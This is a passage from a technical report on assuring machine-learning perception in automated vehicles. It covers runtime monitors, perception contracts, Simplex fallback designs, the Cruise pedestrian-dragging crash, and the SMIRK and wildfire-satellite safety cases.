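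The sample is also small. With 29 of 31 failures caught, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. With no false alarms in 100 normal runs, Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run represents one minute of driving, that would allow about two false alarms an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm. The runs would also have to resemble real roads, where posters, shop windows and reflections can look like pedestrians who then vanish.

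### SafeML in a speed-limit system

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, studied how a monitor's alarm affects a whole system's decisions. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles behind a lead vehicle, in which an ML model reads speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each image of a sign with those in the training images of the sign the model reported. It raises an alarm if the difference in red, green or blue is too large to be due to chance.

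The alarm then enters a *Bayesian network*, a model that combines uncertain evidence, along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and the quality of its sensors. The network calculates the probability of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". These are some of the results for a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h:

| Sign | Alarm | Fully safe | Critical ML failure |
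|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, misread as 60 | No monitor | 42% | 4% |
| 30 km/h, misread as 60 | Raised | 2% | 54% |
| 80 km/h, read correctly | Raised wrongly | 2% | 54% |
| 70 km/h, read correctly | Not raised | 42% | 4% |

Without the monitor, the system classifies a speeding vehicle as safe, because 40 km/h is within the limit it has misread. When the monitor raises an alarm, a failure of the ML model becomes the most probable state. A false alarm produces the same numbers, because they are calculated from probabilities that the researchers built into the network. The experiment therefore shows that the system responds to an alarm, but not that the alarm is usually right.

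Arshadizadeh and colleagues give no overall detection rate. In the ten monitored examples they chose, SafeML raised an alarm for all six signs that the model misread and for two of the four that it read correctly. They also mention that SafeML occasionally misses errors. Colours alone cannot show that the model has read the wrong number, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign contain nearly the same amounts of red, white and black. SafeML can detect that an image is unusually dark, as one of the misread signs was, but it may not raise an alarm when the model misreads a well-lit sign.

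### Detection delay and the time left to act

None of these measures includes time, so an alarm counts as a success even if it comes too late. The fictional car has at most 12 metres in which to react, and only 2 metres if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. It covers those 2 metres in less than the time between four frames.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes mobile phone networks in which a monitor transfers control from a learned controller to a simpler, verified fallback. The paper distinguishes *safe* states from *recoverable* ones, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 20 metres away is still safe in this sense, because it has not hit anyone, but it can no longer stop before reaching her. A monitor that waits until this point to transfer control acts too late, even though the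 system has not yet violated a safety requirement.

Monitors often need several readings to reach a decision. Al-Eryani points out that when a monitor estimates the state from a window of readings, the estimate describes the state only as it was at the start of the window. If the car's monitor used ten frames, its estimate would be 0.45 seconds old, and the car would have travelled more than 6 metres in that time, half of its spare distance. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but, like a longer vote, uses up that distance.

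Engineers should count a dangerous miss as part of the residual hazard if the alarm comes too late to prevent harm. Suppose a monitor eventually reports 90 of every 100 dangerous misses, but only 55 while the car can still stop. The safety argument should then use 55% as the monitor's detection rate rather than 90%.

Some changes are slow enough to monitor over a longer period. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around a farm robot, and advise monitoring over different time spans. The car takes 50 seconds to collect 1,000 frames for comparison with the training data. That is too slow to help with a pedestrian in the road, but the comparison could reveal a lens that has been getting dirtier for a week.

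### Monitors that share the detector's weaknesses

A common objection to monitoring is that a monitor may fail for the same reasons as the detector, because it depends on the same camera, training data or even network. Hodge and colleagues distinguish *filters*, which are part of the ML model, from *wrappers*, which are separate algorithms around it. Filters are efficient, but their performance is closely tied to the model's. Wrappers are more independent, but engineers often have to build each one for a particular model.

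Using the same training data as the monitored component is a more serious weakness in some monitors than in others. An out-of-distribution detector that monitors a pedestrian detector has to use the same data, because its task is to recognise inputs unlike that data. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, both detectors have the same gap, but that gap allows the monitor to flag a wheelchair user as unfamiliar.

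Training the detector and the failure predictor on the same labels is worse. If the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians in dark doorways, developers will train the detector to ignore them and the failure predictor to treat the resulting misses as correct. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained their predictor on photographs that had already been used to train YOLOv8. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on such images than on new ones, so its mistakes on them may be a poor sample of those it will make on the road.

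Separate sensors avoid these problems but can miss faults in the camera image. The runway system's operating-domain check did not rely on the camera, so it was unaffected by blur but also could not detect it.

A monitor that compares two outputs of one model can miss a mistake that affects both. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined a driving model that produces a planned path and a written explanation, such as "turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right". They checked 150 of these explanations by hand and found a third unreliable, mostly because they relied on something that was not in the scene. In one explanation, the model keeps its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle is actually in the next lane. A path that fits this explanation would pass the comparison because both outputs are based on the same mistake.

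The path did not match the explanation in 26 of the 100 cases where the explanation was reliable. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch justifies an alarm. But even Yu and colleagues' best automatic monitor raised many false alarms. Its usefulness also depends on first knowing that the explanation is reliable, which they established by having people look at the scene.

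### When someone attacks the monitor's inputs

An attacker who can corrupt the monitor's inputs can stop it from correctly deciding when to switch to the fallback. Suppose one sensor reports that a pedestrian is 45 metres away and another reports 20. If an attacker may control either sensor, the readings fit a safe situation and a dangerous one equally well. Any algorithm will respond to these readings the same way in both situations, so it will either switch needlessly in the safe one or fail to switch in the dangerous one.

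A third, uncompromised sensor would settle a disagreement between two sensors by majority vote. If an attacker controls q of the sensors that measure the same thing, the car needs at least 2q + 1 of them. Al-Eryani proves a broader version for systems whose sensors measure different things. A monitor that does not override the learned controller until real danger approaches can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. The number is twice q because the attacker can falsify q channels so that q uncompromised ones look like the false ones.

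Error rates are a poor guide here, as they are for attacks on the detector, because an attacker who can create two indistinguishable situations can do so every time. Checking that a reading comes from the camera also does not help if someone has altered the scene in front of it.

A monitor can still choose which way to fail. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on a network whose readings fitted both a safe state and an unsafe one:

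- A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched to the fallback, and the system left its safe region at step 16.
- A monitor that switched as soon as the readings became ambiguous kept the system safe, but gave up the learned controller at step 5.
- A monitor that considered every state consistent with the readings, and switched when the worst of them came close to danger, also kept the system safe and waited until step 13.

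These results come from a simplified linear model without measurement noise. With noise, the last monitor is only as reliable as its test of which states are consistent with the readings.

Trusted channels help most. In Al-Eryani's example, the monitor could at first tolerate two corrupted channels. After counters that phone users cannot falsify were added, bringing their total to three, it could tolerate six, which was all of the untrusted channels. The value of trusted channels depends on whether they can reveal the danger by themselves. A passer-by would find it hard to tamper with the fictional car's wheel-speed sensor, but that sensor cannot detect a pedestrian.

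Even with the most careful of these monitors, an attacker who can make the readings look dangerous enough can force the car to switch at a moment they choose, such as when a lorry is close behind it.

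## Containing an error once it occurs

Detecting an error protects people only if the car acts on it. The response premise of the AMLAS argument (G6.9) is that once monitoring has revealed an error, the car responds in a way that keeps the car within its safety requirements. Possible responses range from driving on as normal to stopping in the road. All of them depend on information that may be wrong, and some can injure people.

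### Riding out a brief gap

The mildest response is to carry on as if the error had not happened. When a lamp post hides a pedestrian and her bounding box disappears, the fictional car keeps her last known position for up to three frames, or 0.15 seconds. In that time an adult walks about 20 centimetres and a running child covers 60, so the old position is still nearly right.

Whether three frames are enough depends on how the misses cluster. If the detector misses her in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, only one gap in 1,000 lasts longer than three frames. If it has a 10% chance per frame of finding her again once it has lost her, 73% of gaps last longer than three frames.

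Engineers can make the software keep a pedestrian's last detected position for longer, but after a full second an adult may be 1.5 metres away from it in any direction. The software then has to treat a circle 3 metres across, about the width of a lane, as occupied. Keeping positions for longer also prolongs false alarms. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a person in a single frame, the car will avoid that shadow for another second.

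The engineers also have to decide what happens when the hold ends. If the software deletes the pedestrian, the car drives on as though the road were empty. Slowing down then has little downside and gives the detector more time to find her again.

### Acting on the riskiest possibility

When the detector reports a pedestrian in the wrong place, the car can sometimes compensate without knowing the pedestrian's true position. Engineers first need to know how wrong the report can be and how much error the controller can tolerate. A *perception contract* combines the two. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such contracts to correct errors while a car is driving.

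Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, and let R be a set of safe states that the car can always stay inside by choosing the right commands. A contract M gives, for each state x, a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* For every state in R, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the real output lies in M(x).
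- *Correctness:* For every state in R, and for any output in M(x), the controller's command keeps the car in R.

Suppose the fictional brake controller starts braking when the reported distance falls to 32 metres. The car needs 28 metres to stop and may travel another 0.7 metres before the next frame, so the largest overestimate a contract can permit without violating correctness is about 3 metres. The box that ends above the pedestrian's feet places her at 40 metres instead of 28, an overestimate far outside the contract. Engineers can establish correctness from the controller's code and the physics of braking, but they need data from the detector to support conformance.

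The car cannot apply the contract directly, because it does not know the true state. For each output y, Miao and colleagues therefore estimate the *preimage* M⁻¹(y), the set of all true states that could have produced y. The car then acts as if the true state were the riskiest one in both this set and R. If fog can make the detector overestimate distances by up to 10 metres, a pedestrian reported at 42 metres could be 32 metres away, so the car starts braking.

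Miao and colleagues prove that the method keeps the car in R if conformance holds. The proof does not use the correctness condition, so the method can help even when the detector's errors are too large for the original controller. The proof assumes that a command that is safe in one state is also safe in any less risky state. This assumption holds when braking for a pedestrian, since a car that can stop for someone 32 metres away can also stop for someone 42 metres away. It is harder to satisfy for steering. A car at the right-hand edge of its lane has to steer left, but the same command would take a car at the left-hand edge out of the lane.

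The method was tested in a simulator, on a car that follows another vehicle along a lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned detectors for the lane and the other vehicle, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in 45 scenarios, all of those with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the corrected drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

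In the other 12, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point, so conformance failed and the proof did not apply. Miao and colleagues had estimated the sets with a neural network, using 5,000 pairs of true states and observations. On new data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

These violations explain why the proof did not cover the 12 scenarios, but they may not fully explain the crashes. If violations were independent, a drive with 100 observations would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing none. Violations probably cluster, but some of the 33 successful drives likely contained them too.

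Whether a perception error led to a failure also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and differed only in how they steered. Using only the third controller would have avoided all 12 failures without any change to the detectors. An entry in the erroneous behaviour log that gives only the size of a perception error therefore omits part of what determines its effect.

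This kind of correction works better when the component reports a pedestrian in the wrong place than when it misses one entirely. If fog can hide a person at any distance, someone could be standing just ahead even when the component reports an empty road. A car that always acted on the riskiest possibility would have to stop whenever it was foggy.

### A simpler controller takes over

Another response is to switch to a different controller. The *Simplex* architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs an unverifiable high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify.

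Suppose the fictional car gains a learned planner that chooses its speed and steering, with the hand-written brake controller as the backup. Switching software checks twenty times a second whether the backup could still stop the car in time if the planner stayed in control for one more cycle. The car travels 0.7 metres per cycle, so the backup has to take over while the car is at least 29 metres from a pedestrian. The car will then stop in time however bad the planner's commands are, provided the switching software, the backup and the brakes work.

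The switching software also needs the pedestrian's position. If that position comes from the learned detector, this design protects her from a bad planner but not from a missed detection.

*Perception Simplex* addresses this with a second obstacle detector, which uses lidar and conventional geometry instead of ML. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain, it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

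$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The guarantee then covers a 1.7-metre pedestrian up to 160 metres away, but it covers someone lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, only up to 20 metres away. On a wet road, the fictional car can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at no more than about 41 km/h. Extending the guarantee to people lying in the road therefore means driving more slowly.

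Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. It has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a parked vehicle that the car would have passed safely. Bansal and colleagues designed *Synergistic Simplex* to avoid some of these stops by letting the safety layer and the ML layer exchange information.

The safety layer sends the ML planner the position of any obstacle the planner has missed, with a request for a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety layer's checks and brakes otherwise. The ML layer in turn sends its lane detections to the safety layer, which uses them to determine how the car responds to an obstacle. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane and does not respond to the rest.

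Safety standards prohibit a verified safety layer from using unverified ML outputs. Bansal and colleagues propose an exception that depends on how information flows between the source of the output and the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer guards:

- The safety layer may use an output from an *independent* function, meaning that no information flows from that function to the obstacle detector or back. They put lane detection in this group.
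- It may not use an *upstream* output, one that the obstacle detector itself relies on, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its guard.
- They also exclude *downstream* outputs, which depend on the obstacle detector, because using them would create a feedback loop that their analysis does not cover.

Under these rules, Synergistic Simplex keeps the guarantee of Perception Simplex that the car will avoid an obstacle even if the learned obstacle detector fails, provided that lane detection is correct. The guarantee also requires working sensors, and it covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, the situation that matters most for the fictional car.

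The assumption about lane detection is also a bigger concession than it may appear. If the lane information was wrong, Perception Simplex would still stop for a missed obstacle, but Synergistic Simplex might place the obstacle in the next lane and only ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless say that a lane fault introduces no new failure modes, and they compare the assumption to assuming that the brakes work, because wrong lane information endangers an automated car in any case.

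Their own formulas show the difference. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If lane detection and the learned obstacle detector both fail, the probability of a system failure is as follows, with an invented example in the last column:

| Design | Probability of system failure | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
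|---|---|---|
| ML layer alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 51% |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal. That is reasonable if double faults are rare, but lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, so low sun might impair both at once.

In simulation, the researchers made the ML layer miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the ML layer alone and stopped in time in all ten with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never hit it, but it completed only one drive in ten with Perception Simplex, compared with seven in ten with the design that used lane information. In a separate simulator, a planner that received the obstacle's position completed 29 of 39 drives. The researchers assumed correct lane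 detection in these scenarios, so the tests show the benefit of relying on it but not the risk.

### Slowing down and handing over

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. A car can usually stop too, but a stationary car in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Engineers therefore often prefer *degraded operation*, in which the system keeps working at reduced speed or with fewer functions.

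The right speed depends on the detector's range. The same calculation as for the person lying in the road gives the fictional car a maximum speed of 41 km/h if rain reduces that range to 20 metres, 28 km/h at 10 metres, and 19 km/h at 5 metres. These are upper limits because they allow no time for the detector to miss a few frames. Applying them also requires an estimate of the current range, which is difficult to make when the system cannot determine how badly the rain has affected its camera.

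Slowing down takes time as well. If the range suddenly falls to 10 metres and the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs three seconds and about 33 metres to slow from 50 to 28 km/h. Throughout that distance it is driving too fast for the reduced range. Harder braking shortens this period but increases the risk of being hit from behind.

Handing control to a driver usually takes even longer. At 50 km/h, the fictional car reaches a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. Pai allows pilots three seconds to react to a warning, and a driver who needed as long would not brake before the car reached the pedestrian. A handover therefore cannot be the response when the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

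Handing control to the driver works better for a condition that the car can predict, such as nightfall. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to take over, a car moving at 50 km/h will travel 139 metres in that time and must drive itself safely until then. The car also needs a response that works without the driver, such as slowing to a stop, in case the driver does not take over. The handover in the daylight entry of the erroneous behaviour log is incomplete without such a response.

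In the Tempe crash, an alert when the software first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact, might have given the operator time to look up and brake. The software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when even an attentive operator would have had almost no time to brake.

### When the response causes harm

The car can also brake for a hazard that does not exist, such as a person on a poster. Suppose it brakes at 4 metres per second squared while another car follows 14 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car will hit the first with a speed difference of about 22 km/h.

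Braking at only 2 metres per second squared would give the driver behind enough time to avoid the collision. But the fictional car would then need 52 metres to stop, which is more than the detector's range. One compromise is to brake gently at first and then harder if the next few frames or the radar confirm that someone is there. This still uses up some of the 12 metres the car has to spare.

Frequent false alarms can cancel out much of a monitor's benefit. Suppose each alarm makes a vehicle stop hard, and one hard stop in 2,000 leads to a rear-end collision. If the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms for each real one, the false alarms cause, on average, one collision for every two real alarms.

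Needless braking has led to a recall. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by the driverless taxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the safety risk is that unexpected braking may lead to a rear-end collision with a road user following closely.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that responding to a real problem can also be dangerous. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped but classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

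Koopman (2024) bases his analysis on an investigation of the crash commissioned by Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the taxi failed to detect the woman's location and misjudged its own location and which part of it had hit her.

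Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car until the first collision (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of her after the other car hit her. When the taxi began to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the taxi had just run over someone, and it did not detect her even though her legs were partly in view of a camera.

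The two analyses differ on the initial impact. Exponent attributes it to the other car throwing the woman into the taxi's path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her, but its software could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 because the collision detection subsystem could make a taxi pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall potentially affected 950 units (NHTSA, 2023).

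Pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact, because it moves the car out of traffic. If engineers had assessed the response only for that situation, they could have found it acceptable. Comparing it with the alternative in both situations gives a different result:

| What has happened | The car stays where it is | The car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle has hit its side | It blocks a lane and may be hit again | It gets out of the way |
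| Someone is trapped underneath | It does not drag them | It drags them |

Engineers therefore have to assess each response in every situation that the car could mistake for the intended one, and compare the possible harms. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. Miao and colleagues choose a command in a similar way, by considering the states that the car cannot rule out. Staying put is not always best, however, since a car stopped on a railway crossing has to move.

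*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that the taxi could have avoided dragging the woman by waiting for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to move. Asking a person for help is too slow when a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian, but a stationary car can often wait.

### Guarding the ML or assuring it

The more engineers trust the ML component, the less they have to rely on these responses. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on how much to trust it. In the *dependability perspective*, engineers trust ML as little as possible and use simpler systems to guard against its errors. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, they seek assurance of the ML component itself through careful training, internal safeguards and automated examination.

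Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability for systems that must very rarely fail, partly because testing cannot provide enough evidence. If all engineers know about a system is that it has run for n hours without a failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, they would have to test it for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

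Conventional aircraft software meets such targets because engineers also examine its design and gain confidence that it contains few or no faults. They cannot examine a neural network in this way. Some researchers try to prove that a network is *robust*, meaning that small changes to an image do not change its output. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these proofs have worked only for relatively simple systems and not for a self-driving car's object detector. Even a proof of robustness would not be enough, because a robust detector could miss the same pedestrian in every slightly altered version of an image.

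But a guard also needs information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems it is difficult to build a guard that does not itself use ML to perceive its environment. For a drone that has to stay within a block of airspace, the guard can use conventional navigation to detect when the drone is leaving. A guard for a car needs the positions of pedestrians. If it takes them from the detector it is guarding, it will miss everyone the detector misses. If it uses only conventional sensing and emergency braking, engineers may be able to verify it, but its interventions may be too crude to accept.

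They propose combining the two kinds of guard, much as nuclear power stations do. A station has a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that provides the real assurance. In a car, one ML-based system would drive, a second with different perception would intervene when the first planned something dangerous, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort.

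Suppose the driving system creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 kilometres and the second system resolves 99% of them. The emergency brake acts once every 100,000 kilometres. If the second system resolves only 90%, the brake acts once every 10,000 kilometres. The extra hard stops are unpleasant and carry some risk of rear-end collisions, but the pedestrian is still protected if the brake works. Engineers therefore need only modest confidence in the second system.

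This protection works only if braking is an adequate response to every serious hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is not. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against collisions from the side at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a *micro-ODD*. In dense traffic, for example, the guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras without ML to look further ahead and slow the car. The car would also need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it was in.

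Bloomfield and Rushby also recognise that relying on ML could improve perception, so that the car finds hazards earlier and more completely and can respond less abruptly. They see the two perspectives as the ends of a spectrum and say that practical systems need both. AMLAS also combines them. Its stages on data, training and verification build confidence in the model, and its argument about erroneous behaviour concerns the system around it.

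Synergistic Simplex is nearer the dependability end, because its obstacle guard is conventional and it relies on ML only for the lanes. Miao and colleagues' correction relies more on ML, because it uses a neural network to estimate which states are possible. The correction's proof would strongly support a safety case if conformance were certain, but 91.2% conformance is far too low for a system that must rarely fail.

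Changing the system's task can sometimes make a conventional guard sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that shares its route with other vehicles and pedestrians. If the bus had its own isolated track, it would no longer need sophisticated ML-based perception.

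## Published safety cases that make the argument

Companies seldom publish the safety cases for their products, so outsiders mostly rely on those from research projects. Four of these are developed enough to compare. They cover an emergency brake for cars, a satellite that reports wildfires, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and a battery charge estimator for electric vehicles.

The safety case for the emergency brake, SMIRK, is the most complete. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK in Sweden with several companies and published the code, the images and a safety case with all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. They believe it is the first complete use of AMLAS by people outside York. Although SMIRK is only a research demonstrator, the companies were so wary of liability that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what.

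### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

A radar finds objects ahead, and the ML component decides whether they are people:

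1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds none, SMIRK does nothing.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compares the pixels around the bounding box with the training images. SMIRK discards the detection if they are too unfamiliar.
4. Hand-written rules reject physically absurd detections, such as a flying pedestrian.
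5. SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The autoencoder runs only after the detector reports a pedestrian, so it can catch a false detection but not a missed pedestrian. This design follows from the hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" (braking for something that is not a pedestrian). They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but reasoned that the driver could still brake in that case, whereas the driver could do nothing about ghost braking. SMIRK therefore does not brake when an input is unusual, and leaves control to the driver.

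That choice is defensible for a system that assists an attentive driver. In a self-driving car, the same response would mean continuing towards something the detector had just classified as a person.

### What the check for strange inputs costs

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes. The developers trained the detector on three of the people, with a cylinder as an example of something that is not a person. Engineers from a different company then verified it on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which the developers had used. These are the results on the 208,884 verification images, set against the requirements as Borg and colleagues wrote them:

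| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone produces too many false detections, and adding the autoencoder fixes this but causes too many repeated misses. Borg and colleagues count the last requirement as met because their results section compares the 2.3% with a limit of 3%. As written, the requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, which sets the limit at 1%. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but the claim that the component meets all its requirements holds only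 if 3% is correct.

Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Almost all of the lost correct detections were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification images. The number of images in which the system missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while for the businesswoman it rose only from 74 to 87. The three people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the worker was probably unfamiliar because of his clothes.

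The autoencoder worked as its designers intended. But SMIRK's operating domain includes road workers, and the system does not brake for people it classifies as unfamiliar.

Another design rule makes a wrong rejection worse. Since the operating domain allows only one object at a time, SMIRK applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" and ignores later frames. SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames a second, so without this rule a single wrong rejection would delay braking by a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h. With the rule, SMIRK never brakes for the person it wrongly rejected. The percentages in the table count frames, not the encounters in which SMIRK would fail to brake.

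### SMIRK's log and simulated drives

The erroneous behaviour log records three weaknesses:

- The detector often misses people who are partly outside the camera's view. It missed them in 165 of 1,031 such images, and the autoencoder raised this to 226.
- It has trouble with distant children. Beyond 80 metres, the detector and autoencoder together missed the child in about a quarter of images.
- The autoencoder cannot reliably tell people from cylinders at close range, so SMIRK does not use it within 10 metres.

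Only the last entry includes a response. For the others, Borg and colleagues say that engineers can use the findings to design responses in the vehicle's other systems. They drew all three entries from test results that also contained the construction worker, but no entry mentions him. A log can therefore omit an error even when the team has evidence of it.

In the written argument for stage 6, Borg and colleagues cite the autoencoder check as support for both the monitoring claim and the response claim. The check works well enough against ghost braking, but both detector weaknesses in the log involve missed pedestrians. The check cannot catch those, so the driver is the safeguard against them.

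For the system-level tests, the team varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, speed and direction, and the car's distance and speed. Of the 2,430 possible combinations, the team ran 25, chosen so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at 58 km/h, almost its full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before hitting them. Both runs count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK brake.

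SMIRK also ignored simple shapes in all 13 scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the settings, and SMIRK passed these too.

The construction worker appears in four pedestrian scenarios, or eight including repeats. The autoencoder rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of him. At that rate, SMIRK would pass all eight tests about three-quarters of the time if each depended on a single image. There were too few simulated drives to reveal this error, which is clear in the verification images.

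### What the SMIRK team thought of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS worked well alongside ISO 21448, and that they could apply both after building a prototype. Their only reservations are that AMLAS leaves many details for each project to work out, and that even a minimal operating domain led to a large safety case.

The simulated scenes contained only what someone had scripted, so they included very few objects that the detector could mistake for a person. The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what a false positive is, because a box that covers only part of a real pedestrian can count as one. When the autoencoder received the whole image, it could recognise nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed any small object. The team therefore settled on using only the contents of the bounding box, stretched to a standard shape.

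The 93% figure in SMIRK's first requirement comes from an example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues tested whether it was workable but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions, which a reviewer might criticize.

Shahbeigi and colleagues start their lane-keeping study from the requirement that the car leave the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. From this they calculate that the lane detector must be right on at least 97.3% of frames. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, citing the system's other safeguards and the results of validation. Readers can at least distinguish the calculated figure from the judgement that lowered it, which they cannot do in the SMIRK safety case.

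### Fire alerts from orbit

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) comes from York and a Scottish space company. It describes eight small satellites that photograph the ground in visible and infrared light. A neural network on board marks the pixels that show active fire, and the satellite sends a short text alert with the location. Sending alerts instead of whole images saves time, because a satellite is within range of its ground station for only a few minutes.

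The two hazards resemble SMIRK's. Emergency services may miss a fire, or they may go to one that does not exist and be unavailable for a real one. The network must find 95% of fires, place them within about 180 metres, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. The false alarm limit is the average for FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service, across the whole United States. Hawkins and colleagues apply it to Oregon alone, so it is generous.

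In the developers' test on 1,000 image tiles, the network raised no false alarms and missed eight fires. A separate team then chose verification images from other parts of the world, and the network failed on every image of an urban area, producing many false detections. The developers already knew that the labels in their training data could wrongly mark intense heat in cities as fire, and the network probably learned the same mistake. It also failed on one other image because it put the fire in the wrong place, and the researchers do not know why.

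The safety case therefore records that the network is unsuitable for urban areas. But the requirements had to hold over urban land too, and a written limitation does not stop a satellite from sending alerts as it passes over a city. Comparing each alert with a map would be an easy safeguard, though the engineers would still have to decide what to do about fires at a city's edge, where many people may be in danger.

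For the system-level test, the researchers recreated the satellite's hardware on the ground and fed it real images of Oregon. They had hoped to compare the results with FIRMS, but the images behind the two sets of detections came from different times. They inspected the images by eye instead and counted errors under three readings of the doubtful pixels:

| Reading | Missed fires | False detections |
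|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

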